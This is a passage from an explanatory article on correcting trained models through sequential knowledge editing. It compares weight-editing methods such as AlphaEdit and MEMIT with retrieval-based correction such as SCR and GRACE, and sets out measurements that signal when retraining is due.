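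Protecting existing answers leaves less room for each new correction. The output layer of Goldberger and colleagues' network receives 150 activations, so once the outputs for 150 independent inputs are held exactly constant, no weight in that layer can change. The room shrinks more slowly if the protected answers only have to stay correct by a safe margin.

### Keeping corrections outside the weights

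Storing corrections outside the model leaves its weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues tested SCR, which keeps the new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. After corrections from the full ZsRE dataset, SCR had 84% efficacy with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 69% for AlphaEdit. It correctly answered 46% of the questions that required reasoning from a new fact.

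SCR needs no editing time, but each query took 1.75 seconds with 1,000 stored facts, compared with 0.83 seconds for the model edited with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit took 14 seconds per edit, or nearly four hours for 1,000 edits. SCR's extra time per query adds up to the same amount after about 15,000 queries, so retrieval takes more total time for a service that handles more queries than that.

Retrieval also gets harder as the store fills up. SCR's efficacy fell from 97% with 10 facts to 85% with 1,000. *HoReN* (2026) describes the difficulty as keeping the routing rule accurate while similar memories accumulate. A strict rule avoids false matches but misses paraphrases. GRACE, which stores replacement hidden states, still had 99% efficacy and perfect locality after 15,000 edits in the *MEMOIR* tests, but only 28% generalisation.

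Image classifiers can't be corrected through a prompt. The nearest equivalent is a patch network such as REASSURE, which adds weights for each region it repairs.

### When to retrain

Retraining at intervals clears the accumulated edits and lets the model learn whatever the errors have in common. It requires the computing time and training data that patching was meant to save. The list of corrections remains useful as training examples and as a test, because the new model may repeat some of the old mistakes. The old weight edits don't apply to the new model, because its activations are different.

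Several measurements can warn a maintainer that retraining is due:

- Earlier corrections start to fail. In the case studies in *HiEdit* (2026), which go up to 20,000 edits, failures of competing methods hit the earlier edits particularly hard. Rerunning the whole list after each batch is cheap.
- The solver finds no solution, or new edits need to be much larger than earlier ones with similar deficits.
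- The norm of an edited matrix keeps rising while its neighbours stay the same.
- Perplexity rises on ordinary text. Perplexity is high when a language model gives low probability to the words that actually come next, and *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites earlier work that found it effective for detecting collapse.

MEMIT failed suddenly between 500 and 1,000 edits, which is a reason to run these checks after every batch and keep the last version that passed.

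Patching can also stop being worthwhile long before the model's performance collapses. Suppose a model answers a million questions a day, and 200 corrections each fix a wrong answer that five users a day would have received. Together, the corrections prevent 1,000 wrong answers a day. If they also lower accuracy on the other questions by 0.1 percentage points, they introduce about as many wrong answers as they prevent. If the next batch of corrections lowers accuracy further, the maintainer would do better to go back to the original weights and retrain.
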